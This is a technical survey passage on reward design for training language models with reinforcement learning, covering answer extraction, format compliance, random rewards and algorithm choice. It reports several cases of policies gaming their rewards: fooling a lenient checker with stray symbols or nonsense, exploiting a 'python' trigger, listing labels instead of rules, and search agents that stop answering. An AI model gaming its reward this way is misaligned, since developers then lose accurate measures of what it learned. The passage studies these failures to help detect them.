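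The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6 on the benchmarks, compared with 57.3 with the checker that had not been fine-tuned and 55.0 with the rules alone. Most of the responses that the checker wrongly accepted were either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text.

A policy can find such a trick by chance, since it samples its responses at random and occasionally produces a broken one. If the checker accepts that response, training can make the trick more common, just as it can with a rare habit of boxing answers, because the same nonsense can serve as the answer to every problem.

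Huang and colleagues also tested several checkers by giving them 13 kinds of nonsense or manipulative answers to 471 problems. The fine-tuned checker accepted 29.5% of answers made up of stray symbols, and the original version accepted 23.6%. Yet the policy never exploited the original version during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to learn how to fool it, in which case a stronger one might.

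Larger checkers accepted fewer wrong answers on average, but not consistently. One math model with 72 billion parameters accepted 37.8% of the wrong answers in one category.

The two versions of xVerify did better, accepting no more than 1.1% of the wrong answers in any of the six categories that Huang and colleagues highlight. Unlike the fine-tuned checker, xVerify gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, so there is no written reasoning for a misleading answer to influence. When Huang and colleagues used the larger version as a reward, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 21.7%. xVerify and the fine-tuned checker also differ in size and training data, so this run doesn't prove that leaving out the reasoning made the difference.

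### Errors that a policy can reproduce

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm from a checker's error depends less on how often the error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning, but if the policy learns to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts, accuracy may stall or collapse.

In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, accuracy ended at 0.6% when the reward wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% under an accurate reward. When the trigger for this error was instead opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because using it raised the expected reward too little.

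A reward can accept wrong answers often and still do comparatively little harm. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accept many programs that more thorough tests reject. In one surveyed study, training on these weak tests inflated the reward by about eight points but did not change accuracy on held-out problems, and the errors did not become more common over 800 steps. Presumably the bugs that the tests missed differed between exercises, so the model had no single trick to learn.

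Whether training collapses also depends partly on chance. When researchers trained a policy against a language-model judge on MATH problems, five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers. The other five did not collapse, although the judge had the same weakness. A single successful run, like the one with xVerify, is therefore limited evidence that a reward is safe.

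A check written as a program can also accept wrong answers. In one set of logic puzzles, models were supposed to find a general rule, but the program checked only the labels they predicted for the examples. Trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

This conclusion suggests that the three GSM8K extractors carry different risks. A policy could exploit "number anywhere" on every problem by listing many numbers. "Last number" checks only one number per response, so listing doesn't help, and it accepts a wrong final answer only if the response happens to end on the right number. In the run trained on "number anywhere", the share of responses containing the right number rose by 12.1 points, but last-number accuracy rose by only 7.7. This gap is consistent with mild exploitation, but it could also be noise because it comes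 from a single short run.

Gupta and Joshi also warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and several central results each come from a single random seed. The remedies are even less certain. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty reward with an accurate one every ten steps, learning that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required an accurate reward every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

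### Precise rewards for instruction following

The same trade-off arises when a reward covers instructions rather than math answers. A program can check that a response is valid JSON or under 100 words, but judging whether its tone is polite takes a language model. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, compared training on the two kinds of instruction. (They are a different group from the Zeng and colleagues who trained the ten base models.) They used GRPO, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and averaged scores over five benchmarks:

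| Model | Before training | Program-checked only | Judge-scored only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

All four models did better when trained on program-checked instructions than on judge-scored ones, even though the program-checked instructions made up only 22.3% of the full dataset. Three of the five benchmarks contain only instructions that a program can check, which favours that kind of training. On the other two, program-checked training led by at most two points, and on one of them the Llama model did slightly better with judge-scored training.

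The paper also describes program-checked training as consistently better than the mixture, but each approach did better on two of the four models. Adding the judge-scored data required extra training and brought little benefit, though it didn't clearly do harm.

The judge was much less reliable than the program. The program caught 81.2% of the responses that human labelers marked as breaking an instruction, while the judge caught only 20.9% on the instructions it had to score. This rose to 54.7% when the judge considered one instruction at a time.

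The model trained only on judge-scored instructions earned about 4% more reward during training but did about 2% worse on the tests, which the paper treats as a sign of exploitation. The higher reward alone doesn't show exploitation, because the two models followed different instructions and a lenient judge gives high scores from the start.

A separate test supports the distinction between random and exploitable errors. The researchers replaced randomly chosen rewards from the program with 1. Replacing up to 10% of the rewards did no harm, but performance declined overall at higher rates. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors, so they only weaken the signal.

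### A strict recipe and the compliance it needs

For math rewards, Verma recommends three steps:

- **Use a fixed place for the answer.** The prompt, and a supervised warm-up if necessary, should get the model to put its final answer in a box.
- **Refuse to guess.** A missing or malformed box means no reward, as in the 42-dollar example.
- **Compare values.** Use a library such as Math-Verify instead of a string comparison.

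The recipe requires the answer to appear in a specific place but accepts equivalent notations. This makes sense because treating 1/2 and 0.5 as equal gives the policy little opportunity to earn reward for wrong answers.

After a misleading evaluation of a Qwen3 model, Verma concluded that an answer extractor should not guess. The model often used up its 512-token limit on reasoning before it reached the box, and a fallback pattern then picked up a number from the middle of the working. The extractor therefore found an answer in nearly every response, which hid the truncation and made the model look broken. Verma raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, turned off the reasoning mode and accepted only boxed answers. The trained model then scored 90.5% and the original model 89.5%, a difference of two answers on 200 problems. Strict extraction alone would have shown that the truncated responses had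 no final answer, though it would not have prevented the truncation.

Verma's recipe is meant for a model that already uses the box fairly often. Verma starts from an instruction-tuned model and, if its outputs are malformed, first trains it on a few hundred worked solutions. In Verma's main GSM8K run, Qwen3-4B scored 81.7% under box-only extraction before reinforcement learning, so at least that share of its responses must already have contained a box. After reinforcement learning, it scored 94.9%.

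Verma gives no minimum level of compliance, but the model can start well below 81.7%. In the June experiment, the strict-tag extractor accepted 46 of the 500 responses (9.2%), and the policy trained with that extractor learned to use the tags. That rate is just above 8.3%, the point below which Aphale and Liu calculated that most groups of eight carry no signal. The earlier policy that boxes only 2% of its answers is far below that point, so such a model needs the warm-up.

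## Telling a format problem from a missing skill

A strict score near zero can mean that a model needs a warm-up on the answer format or that it can't solve the problems. If it can't solve them, teaching it to box its answers will help very little. A few hundred rollouts are usually enough to tell the difference, and they take far less compute than a failed run.

### Scoring the same rollouts twice

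The developer samples responses with the prompt, token limit and temperature planned for training, then scores each response both strictly and flexibly. Suppose two models each produce 200 rollouts, and the strict reward accepts four from each. The last two rows assume that all problems are equally hard:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 2% | 2% |
| Flexible score | 40% | 3% |
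| Share of correct answers in the required format | 5% | 67% |
| All-zero groups of eight under the strict reward | 85% | 85% |
| All-zero groups of eight with perfect compliance | 2% | 78% |

Under the strict reward, the two runs would look the same at first. Model A has a format problem, so a better prompt, a short warm-up or a flexible reward could raise its reward rate twentyfold. The same changes could raise model B's rate from 2% to 3% at most. Model B needs easier problems, partial credit that leads towards full solutions, training on worked solutions, or a stronger base model.

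With only six correct answers in 200, model B's true rate could be from about 1% to 6%, far below 40%. The rollouts should cover many different problems, because repeated attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together.

Both diagnoses depend on the flexible extractor, so the developer should also read some responses. For model A, these should be the 76 that only the flexible extractor accepted. If a third of them ended on the right number by chance, the model's real score is about 27%, and it still has a format problem.

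For model B, the responses that both extractors rejected are the informative ones. Some may contain right answers that the flexible extractor missed, perhaps because of a final period. Others may have reached the token limit before giving an answer. Lyu (2026) had this problem in *Same Answer, New Box* with the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Almost all of its outputs ran to the 2,048-token limit, so even an extractor designed to read several answer forms couldn't measure the model's skill.

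A prompt can also keep a model from showing a skill it has, as the R1 template did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Repeating the test with worked examples in the prompt is worthwhile before concluding that model B can't do the mathematics.

Lyu also recommends reporting the extraction rate, the share of responses in which the extractor finds any answer. A low rate points to a format problem or truncation. If the extractor finds an answer in most responses and nearly all of those answers are wrong, as with OLMo-2-1B under the bare tag template, better format compliance won't help.

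### Starved and finished runs

A flat reward curve can mean that the policy has nothing to learn from or that it has already learned what it can. The zero-variance fraction, which is the share of groups whose rollouts all received the same reward, helps distinguish these cases.

Verma logs this number from the start of a run. If most groups have no variance, Verma considers the run starved and changes the reward. If the groups still have variance and the average reward is close to a sensible ceiling, the run has finished, as Verma's GSM8K run did at about 94–95%.

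This rule needs a correction, because a finished run also has many groups without variance. A policy that solves 95% of its problems gets all eight rollouts right in 66% of groups, exactly as often as a policy that solves 5% gets all eight wrong. Counting the two kinds of group separately removes the ambiguity:

| Policy | Average reward | Groups all wrong | Groups all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves each problem 5% of the time | 0.05 | 66% | almost none |
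| Solves each problem 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Solves each problem 95% of the time | 0.95 | almost none | 66% |
| Always solves half the problems, never the rest | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

The policy in the first row gets too little reward to learn much, and the one in the third row has nearly finished learning. The second and fourth policies have the same average reward, but the second can learn from almost every group, while the fourth can't learn from any. More training on the same data wouldn't help the fourth policy, which needs different problems or partial credit.

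Verma nearly stopped a run that was training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems, with a right-or-wrong reward and eight rollouts per prompt. In about 70% of steps every rollout was wrong, so the reward and the loss were both exactly zero. Verma drafted an order to end the run because of these steps, but then reread the remaining ones, where the reward averaged 0.48.

Those two numbers are also evidence about the cause. The average reward across all steps was about 0.14. If every rollout had had a 14% chance of success, even a step with only one group of eight would have been all wrong just 29% of the time. So the problems must have varied greatly in difficulty. The model failed every attempt at most of them and solved the others about half the time.

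A format problem would normally look different. When the earlier policy that boxes 2% of its answers gets any reward in a group of eight, it usually gets just one, so its mixed groups would average about 0.13. An average of 0.48 suggests that the 32B model could both solve some problems and write the answers where the extractor looked. (The distinction is less clear if compliance itself varies a lot between prompts.)

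When a new run's reward is flat, Verma checks whether the rollouts are finishing, then whether the extractor is finding answers, then whether the groups vary, before changing the algorithm. In Verma's first attempt at Countdown, a number puzzle, the length limit cut off every rollout. The reward began to rise once the responses had room to finish.

### Whether the gain is reasoning or compliance

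Double scoring also works after training. The developer scores saved outputs from the starting model and the trained model with both the strict and flexible matchers. If the strict score rises more than the flexible score, the extra gain comes from better compliance with the required format.

Du and colleagues reported both strict and flexible accuracy in their September 2026 study. Training on GSM8K's grade-school problems with GRPO raised strict accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems by 13 percentage points, but flexible accuracy by only 3. The model had mostly learned to mark its answers in the expected format, although a reader who saw only the strict score might think it had learned competition mathematics.

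Even the three points could be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for a flexible accuracy of 27.5% elsewhere in the paper runs from 20.3% to 36.1%.

One of the paper's examples shows where the gain under strict matching comes from. On a problem about selling DVDs, the untrained model reached the right answer, 7, but left out the answer tags. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the tags.

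Du and colleagues also report that strict accuracy roughly equals flexible accuracy times the share of responses with tags. Their largest absolute error is for the untrained model, where the formula predicts 0.025 and the measured accuracy is 0.050. Because the formula is off by a factor of two when compliance is low, scoring the responses both ways is safer than estimating one score from the other.

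In the same study, adding worked examples to the prompt raised an untrained model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the trained model scored without examples. On MATH-500, examples raised the untrained model's score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%. Training therefore helped only slightly more than worked examples did on GSM8K, but much more on MATH-500.

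The problem also affects published models. Lyu compared four 7B models that Zeng's group had trained on mathematics with their base models, using multiple-choice tests in other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points when answers were scored with extractors copied from public code. It was only 4.0 points on the same outputs with an extractor that accepted a stated answer in the box or in the text. So 82% of the original gain came from format. The estimate was 77% when language models read the responses instead. Typically, the base model had written "The correct answer is B" and the trained model had put the B in a box.

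Nearly all of the reported gain comes from extractors that look in the box first, which Lyu chose to use on these tests, so the 82% format share doesn't necessarily apply to the gains Zeng and colleagues published. With an extractor that also reads letters in the text, closer to what Zeng and colleagues used, the format share was 56%. For a 32B Qwen model trained with DAPO, the share was about 2%. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the base models already boxed nearly all the answers that Lyu's extractor could read, so moving answers into the box explains almost none of the gain there.

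The starting model also needs a score under exactly the same settings. Without one, the 90.5% in Verma's corrected GSM8K evaluation would have looked like a triumph next to the misleading first score. The untrained model's 89.5% was only one point lower, and on 200 problems the standard error of such a difference is about three points. (This model had been trained by distillation from a stronger model, but the same check applies to reinforcement learning.)

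### Format and length as substitute rewards

If much of an early gain comes from format compliance, a reward that ignores correctness should reproduce it. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025; not the Xin who audited checkers) tested this with GRPO on 17,000 math problems. One reward gave 1 to any response in the right mathematical format, even if the answer was wrong. Another added a length score, which peaked when a response used half the available tokens and turned negative near the limit. A badly formatted response could earn at most 0, so length alone could not earn a positive reward.

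For about the first 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as much with the format reward as with a correctness reward, and this period accounted for about 85% of the total gain. The format-only run then levelled off. The table shows average scores on three math benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
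| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B (from Llama-3.1) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mathstral-7B (from Mistral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

The format reward produced 91% of the gain from the correctness reward for the 7B Qwen model, 59% for OctoThinker and 44% for Mathstral. Rewarding correct answers therefore mattered more for the last two models, while DeepSeek-Math-7B gained as much from the format reward as from the correctness reward. Xin and colleagues say that rewarding format and length together reaches more than 90% of the performance of correctness training, but they compare final scores, which include what the model could do before training. Measured by gain, the figure is 78% for the 72B model and 85% for OctoThinker.

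The 3.8-point lead of the format-and-length reward over the correctness reward on the 7B model is also weak evidence, because more than half of it comes from two extra problems solved on the 30-question AIME.

Rewarding format alone can also destroy accuracy, as it did in the small GSM8K run. When it works, it is a useful baseline, because if a new training method does no better, its results are not evidence that it teaches mathematics.

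### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information even about format. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Under the earlier noise model, a random reward has J = 0 and should produce no learning. Random rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

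Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes should cancel. But once a token's probability has fallen more than 20% below its old value, clipping blocks further pushes down and still allows pushes up. If the probability has risen more than 20%, clipping blocks further pushes up instead. A token that starts above 83% can't rise that far, so clipping only biases it upward. Training then strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Random or otherwise uninformative rewards raised the share of such responses from 65% to more than 90%.

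A rival explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, both rates were zero. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards, with partial credit for close answers, led to steady improvement, while random rewards gave no reliable gain.

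Part of the effect comes from low starting scores. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's chat template lowered the untrained model's MATH-500 score by more than 20 points, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* had also reported a large gain, without training, from a prompt with no useful content. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardised evaluations. According to Lyu, most of the papers gave the untrained models lower scores than the official ones.

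Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both main accounts. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the paper found that the clipping bias was too small to provide a learning signal and that models outside the Qwen family also improved. Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. This would also fit a result that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers as evidence of contamination, in which Qwen3-8B improved under incorrect rewards while a Llama and an OLMo model stayed flat. Qwen3-8B started out much stronger than those two models, and it showed weaker signs of recalling memorised answers than Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

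The most recent evidence suggests that leaked benchmarks don't explain all the gains from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used synthetic arithmetic problems to fine-tune versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. In the version saved at the end of the main pretraining stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. In a version saved shortly afterwards, when the developers had switched to more carefully chosen data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

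The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four of them rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%, and they accounted for the whole gain. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. This may be why other researchers saw no benefit on OLMo 2.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and put the answer after four hash signs, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. They suggest that the instruction brings out abilities the model already has, but acknowledge that the change may be superficial. Since the instruction also specifies the answer format, in some runs the model may have learned only to finish and mark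 its answers. Scoring the outputs with flexible matching as well would test this.

In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still considered the question open, partly because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. Each explanation may account for part of the effect. Whatever the answer, a gain by a Qwen model on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a reward works. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family, using benchmarks newer than the model, and comparing the results with runs that use random and format-only rewards.

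### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Low strict score, high flexible score | Right answers in the wrong place or form | Read responses that only the flexible extractor accepts |
| Both scores low | Missing skill, truncation or an unsuitable prompt | Read rejected responses, then retry with more tokens and worked examples |
| Reward near zero, most groups all wrong | Starved run | Check truncation and extraction, then the average reward in mixed groups |
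| Reward high and flat, most groups all right | Finished run | Test on harder problems |
| Reward flat in the middle, many groups all wrong and many all right | Few problems left that the policy solves only sometimes | Measure the success rate on each problem |
| Strict accuracy rises, flexible accuracy doesn't | Compliance | Rescore the starting model's outputs with a second extractor |
| Random or format-only reward works almost as well as the real one | Recovery from a poor template, memorised problems or stronger existing habits | Repeat on newer problems and another model family |

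## How much the reward matters compared with the algorithm

A developer whose run has stalled can change the reward or the training algorithm. Here, the reward is the function that scores each response, and the algorithm is everything that turns those scores into new weights, including the group comparison, the clipping and the number of rollouts. The claim to test is that, in some settings, changing the reward affects final accuracy more than changing the algorithm does.

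### When every rollout scores zero

Most of the algorithms used for this kind of training share one form:

update = average of (r_i − b) × (the direction that makes rollout i more likely)

The algorithms differ mainly in b, the score they compare each reward with. GRPO uses the group's average reward as b, then divides the difference between the reward and b by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO skips the division. RLOO uses the average of the other rollouts in the group, and PPO uses its second network's prediction. REINFORCE can leave b out. If every reward in the run is 0, b and the update are also 0, though PPO's network first has to learn to predict 0.

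When right and wrong answers all score 0, the rewards contain no information about which responses are better, so no formula can recover that information from them.

This proves that changing the algorithm can't help. Changing the reward may not help either, because a flexible reward helps only if the policy already writes correct answers that the strict reward marks wrong.

Some methods fall outside the argument because they use other information. An exploration bonus, which is a change of reward by the definition above, gives higher scores to responses unlike earlier ones, so two wrong rollouts can score differently. Learning from demonstrations, as in a supervised warm-up, adds correct answers that the policy did not generate. An algorithm can also set b to a fixed number. If b is 0.5 and every reward is 0, the update makes every sampled response less likely, but it does not push the policy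 towards the box in particular.

### Four methods that never earned a reward

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the extreme case on a puzzle. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with arms running out from a centre, and has to write the path from the centre to the tip of a given arm. The reward compares the model's boxed path with the true one. In the hard version, the star has ten arms with ten points each.

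They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with four methods:

- **Dr. GRPO** served as the plain baseline, with five rollouts per question.
- **VinePPO** scores each step of a solution separately. It samples three continuations from just before the step and three from just after, and credits the step with the change in success rate.
- **Rewarding Progress** scores steps in a similar way, but a separate helper model writes the continuations.
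- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** aims for at least one correct answer among several attempts, which should encourage variety.

None of the methods ever earned a reward on the hard puzzle, although three were designed for tasks where success is rare. The step scores failed because they measure how much each step changes the success rate, and that change is always zero if no continuation ever succeeds. Training VinePPO and Rewarding Progress for about five times as long made no difference.

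Prakash and Buvanesh then gave Rewarding Progress two stronger helpers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. With these helpers, about 50% and 60% of the step scores were no longer zero. The policy still failed, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect the helpers worked too differently from the policy. So a denser reward doesn't guarantee learning either, and this experiment is evidence against the reward as much as against the algorithm.

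The same four methods all succeeded on a star with three arms of three points, where the model started at about 20%. This also makes formatting an unlikely cause of the failures, since the model could evidently put a path in a box. VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO on this star, but its extra sampling makes each iteration roughly five times slower.

Dr. GRPO finally learned to solve the hard puzzles, with the same reward as before, when the researchers mixed in an equal number of easier stars with five arms of five points. The easier puzzles accounted for most of the improvement. The helper that solved about 65% of the hard puzzles had trained only on these easier stars.

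Some easy puzzles did not help. When the easy puzzles had two arms of five points, the model learned to check two arms and then answer, and when they had five arms of two points, it learned to look the answer up in the list. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. Mixing all the versions worked, so a developer does not need to know in advance which difficulty is right.

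The study covers one small model and one artificial task, and the researchers wrote their own versions of several methods. They deliberately left out supervised warm-ups. No one appears to have tried the equivalent for format, mixing in prompts on which the policy already uses the box.

### What an algorithm can do with a few successes

Once some reward arrives, the choice of algorithm starts to matter. Take the earlier policy that solves 40% of its problems and boxes 2% of its answers, with groups of eight. The last column is for the same policy if it never uses the box:

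| Change | Boxes 2% of answers | Never boxes |
|---|---|---|
| None (strict reward, GRPO) | 6% of groups give a signal | No signal |
| Dynamic sampling | Every group kept gives a signal, for 16 times the sampling | The batch never fills |
| Groups of 64 | 40% of groups give a signal, for 8 times the sampling | No signal |
| Dr. GRPO | 6% of groups, with different weights | No signal |
| Flexible reward | 98% of groups give a signal | 98% of groups give a signal |

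Dynamic sampling is the best-known part of DAPO. Before each update, the program discards every group whose rollouts all received the same reward and samples new prompts until the batch is full. Verma recommends it above DAPO's other changes for math, but points out that the discarded rollouts still use computation. To fill a batch with 64 useful groups, this policy would have to generate about 8,200 responses instead of 512. The share of all generated responses that earn a reward stays at 0.8%, so dynamic sampling puts more signal in each batch without producing more per response. The extra sampling decreases as the policy learns, and at 10% compliance, filling the batch takes less than four times the usual sampling.

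DAPO also raises the limit on how much training can increase a token's probability before the policy samples again. This matters for behaviors the model rarely produces, because the usual limit is 20% of the token's probability at sampling. A token with a 2% probability, for example, stops being pushed up once it reaches 2.4%.

Dr. GRPO, from Liu and colleagues, removes two divisions from GRPO, one by the standard deviation of the rewards and one by response length. Removing the first takes away some of the extra weight that GRPO gives to a lone success, which doesn't help a policy that seldom uses the box. Dividing by length makes the penalty on each token of a wrong 2,000-token response a quarter as strong as on a wrong 500-token one, so a policy can reduce the penalty per token by writing longer responses. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each algorithm, accuracy was similar,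 but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter.

Some algorithms with different names differ only slightly. RLOO's advantages equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by a constant (8/7 in a group of eight). Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's formula does not contain it.

### Where GRPO's normalisation fails

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, make the best case that the algorithm matters too. They trained two small instruction-tuned models on prompts with one to six constraints, such as a required ending or a forbidden word. The reward was the share of constraints satisfied, so it could take only a few values. They describe three problems with GRPO's normalisation when rewards are this coarse. It turns small differences in reward into large advantages, as it does with a small format bonus. It gets no signal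 from groups in which every response has the same reward. It also ignores the overall level of the scores, so a group split equally between responses that satisfy none and one of five constraints gets the same advantages as a group split equally between four and five.

Their main remedy for zero-variance groups and for this blindness to level adds a second advantage, measured from a fixed score of 0.5:

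δ_i = 2√C × (r_i − 0.5)

Here C is the number of constraints. With four constraints, a response that satisfies them all gets +2 and one that satisfies none gets −2, regardless of how the rest of the group did. The algorithm gives this term a weight of 0.2 and the usual GRPO advantage a weight of 0.8, so if every response in a group fails all four constraints, each gets −0.4 instead of 0. If every response satisfies exactly half the constraints, each still gets 0. The full method also samples each group at several temperatures, limits the size of the advantages and penalises failures more heavily than it rewards successes.

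The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each model satisfied every constraint, with groups of eight:

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, IFEval | 45.1 | 62.4 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, new test set | 18.8 | 29.0 | 32.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, FollowBench | 52.9 | 53.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 46.8 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, new test set | 20.8 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
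| Llama-3.2-3B, FollowBench | 59.8 | 58.9 | 59.1 |

On average, plain GRPO added 7.1 points and the full method added another 1.9. Most of that extra gain came from Gemma. Simpler versions beat the full method on several tests, and no version was best on every test. The extra gain is probably real for Gemma, but it is modest compared with the gain from plain GRPO.

Changes to the algorithm can have much larger effects when a run is unstable. Verma trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. A GRPO run had collapsed by step 10. With GSPO, which compares old and new probabilities for whole responses instead of single tokens, accuracy rose from 1.2% to 29.7% in 20 steps. But a later GRPO run on the same model remained stable for all 50 steps, so the algorithm was not the only cause of the collapse.

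A minor setting can also deprive a run of learning signal even when the reward is good. Verma's chapter "The Best Practice That Stalled Learning" describes turning on an option that ignores any response cut off by the length limit. Guides recommend it because a truncated response may not be wrong. In this run, so many responses hit the limit that the option discarded most of the batch. If only two of eight rollouts survive and each has a 40% chance of success, 48% of groups give a signal, compared with 98% when all eight survive. Verma fixed the problem by raising the length limit. The chapter reports no accuracy figures, and the episode is little help in comparing reward with algorithm, but it shows that a reward curve can stay flat because of something other than the reward function or the update formula.

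### Experiments that vary both

Few experiments change the reward and the algorithm in the same setting. Three of them allow a comparison.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026; not the Wu and colleagues who tested Qwen for memorised problems) trained Qwen2.5 models to plan trips with search tools. They compared four rewards under GRPO, ranging from credit for every satisfied check to credit only for a perfect plan. They then compared GRPO with DAPO and with ARPO, which starts extra attempts at points where the model is uncertain.

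Xu and colleagues, whose search agents learned to stop answering under F1, compared three rewards under PPO and three algorithms under exact match. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 7B Qwen model on a text adventure game, and combined three rewards with both PPO and RLOO. The table shows the gap between the best and worst option in percentage points. For the game, it compares averages over the other factor:

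| Task and model | Gap between rewards | Gap between algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning, 1.5B | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Trip planning, 3B | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Trip planning, 7B | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Search, 3B | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Search, 7B | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Text game, 7B | 18.5 | 5.7 |

The gap between rewards is larger than the gap between algorithms in five of the six rows, but mostly by a tiny amount. On 1,000 test trips, the standard error of a difference between two models is about two points. The trip-planning study also tried four rewards but only three algorithms, and four equally good options will spread about 20% wider than three by chance.

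The one row that favours the algorithm is for the 1.5B model. Wu and colleagues compared algorithms on that model using the reward that had given GRPO its lowest score, whereas for the 7B model they used the reward that had given GRPO its highest. They conclude that small models need algorithms that explore more, but DAPO and ARPO may have helped partly by compensating for a poor reward. At 7B, plain GRPO was best, and ARPO took about 50% more computing time.

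Other choices mattered more than either the reward or the algorithm. Training the 3B model only on hard trips gave a success rate of 25.9%, compared with 49.9% for a mixture of easy, medium and hard trips. The training data also decided the outcome in the star puzzle. Wu and colleagues had also given every model a supervised warm-up. Before it, the models succeeded on at most 0.1% of trips, so without it they might have learned nothing, whichever reward or algorithm was used.

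The search study contains a small crossed experiment that its own tables do not set out. Its final agent combined REINFORCE with the penalised F1 reward, which completes a set of four scores for each model:

| Model and algorithm | Exact match | F1 with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.297 | 0.321 |
| 3B, REINFORCE | 0.328 | 0.331 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.422 | 0.429 |
| 7B, REINFORCE | 0.437 | 0.442 |

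In this comparison, the algorithm matters more than the reward. Switching to REINFORCE adds 2.1 points on average for the 3B model and 1.4 for the 7B model, while switching the reward adds 1.4 and 0.6. The reward had the larger effect in the earlier table because that comparison included plain F1, which made training collapse.

The gains from improving the reward and the algorithm also overlap. On the 3B model, the better reward adds 2.4 points under PPO but only 0.3 under REINFORCE. All these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds in the Leiden study, where scores for a single reward varied by three to five points. Final scores also don't reflect how stable training was. Xu and colleagues report that GRPO often collapsed, yet its score of 0.433 on the 7B model is higher than PPO's.

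The text game gives the clearest sign that the two choices interact. The model started at 0.29:

| Average steps between rewards | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

With rewards about every three steps, PPO learned nothing, while RLOO nearly doubled the starting score. In a standard breakdown of the variation among the six scores, the reward accounts for 51%, the algorithm for 7%, and the pairing of the two for 42%. Some of that 42% could be noise, because there is only one score per combination. If it is real, the reward's effect depends on the algorithm, so no single number can describe how much the reward matters.

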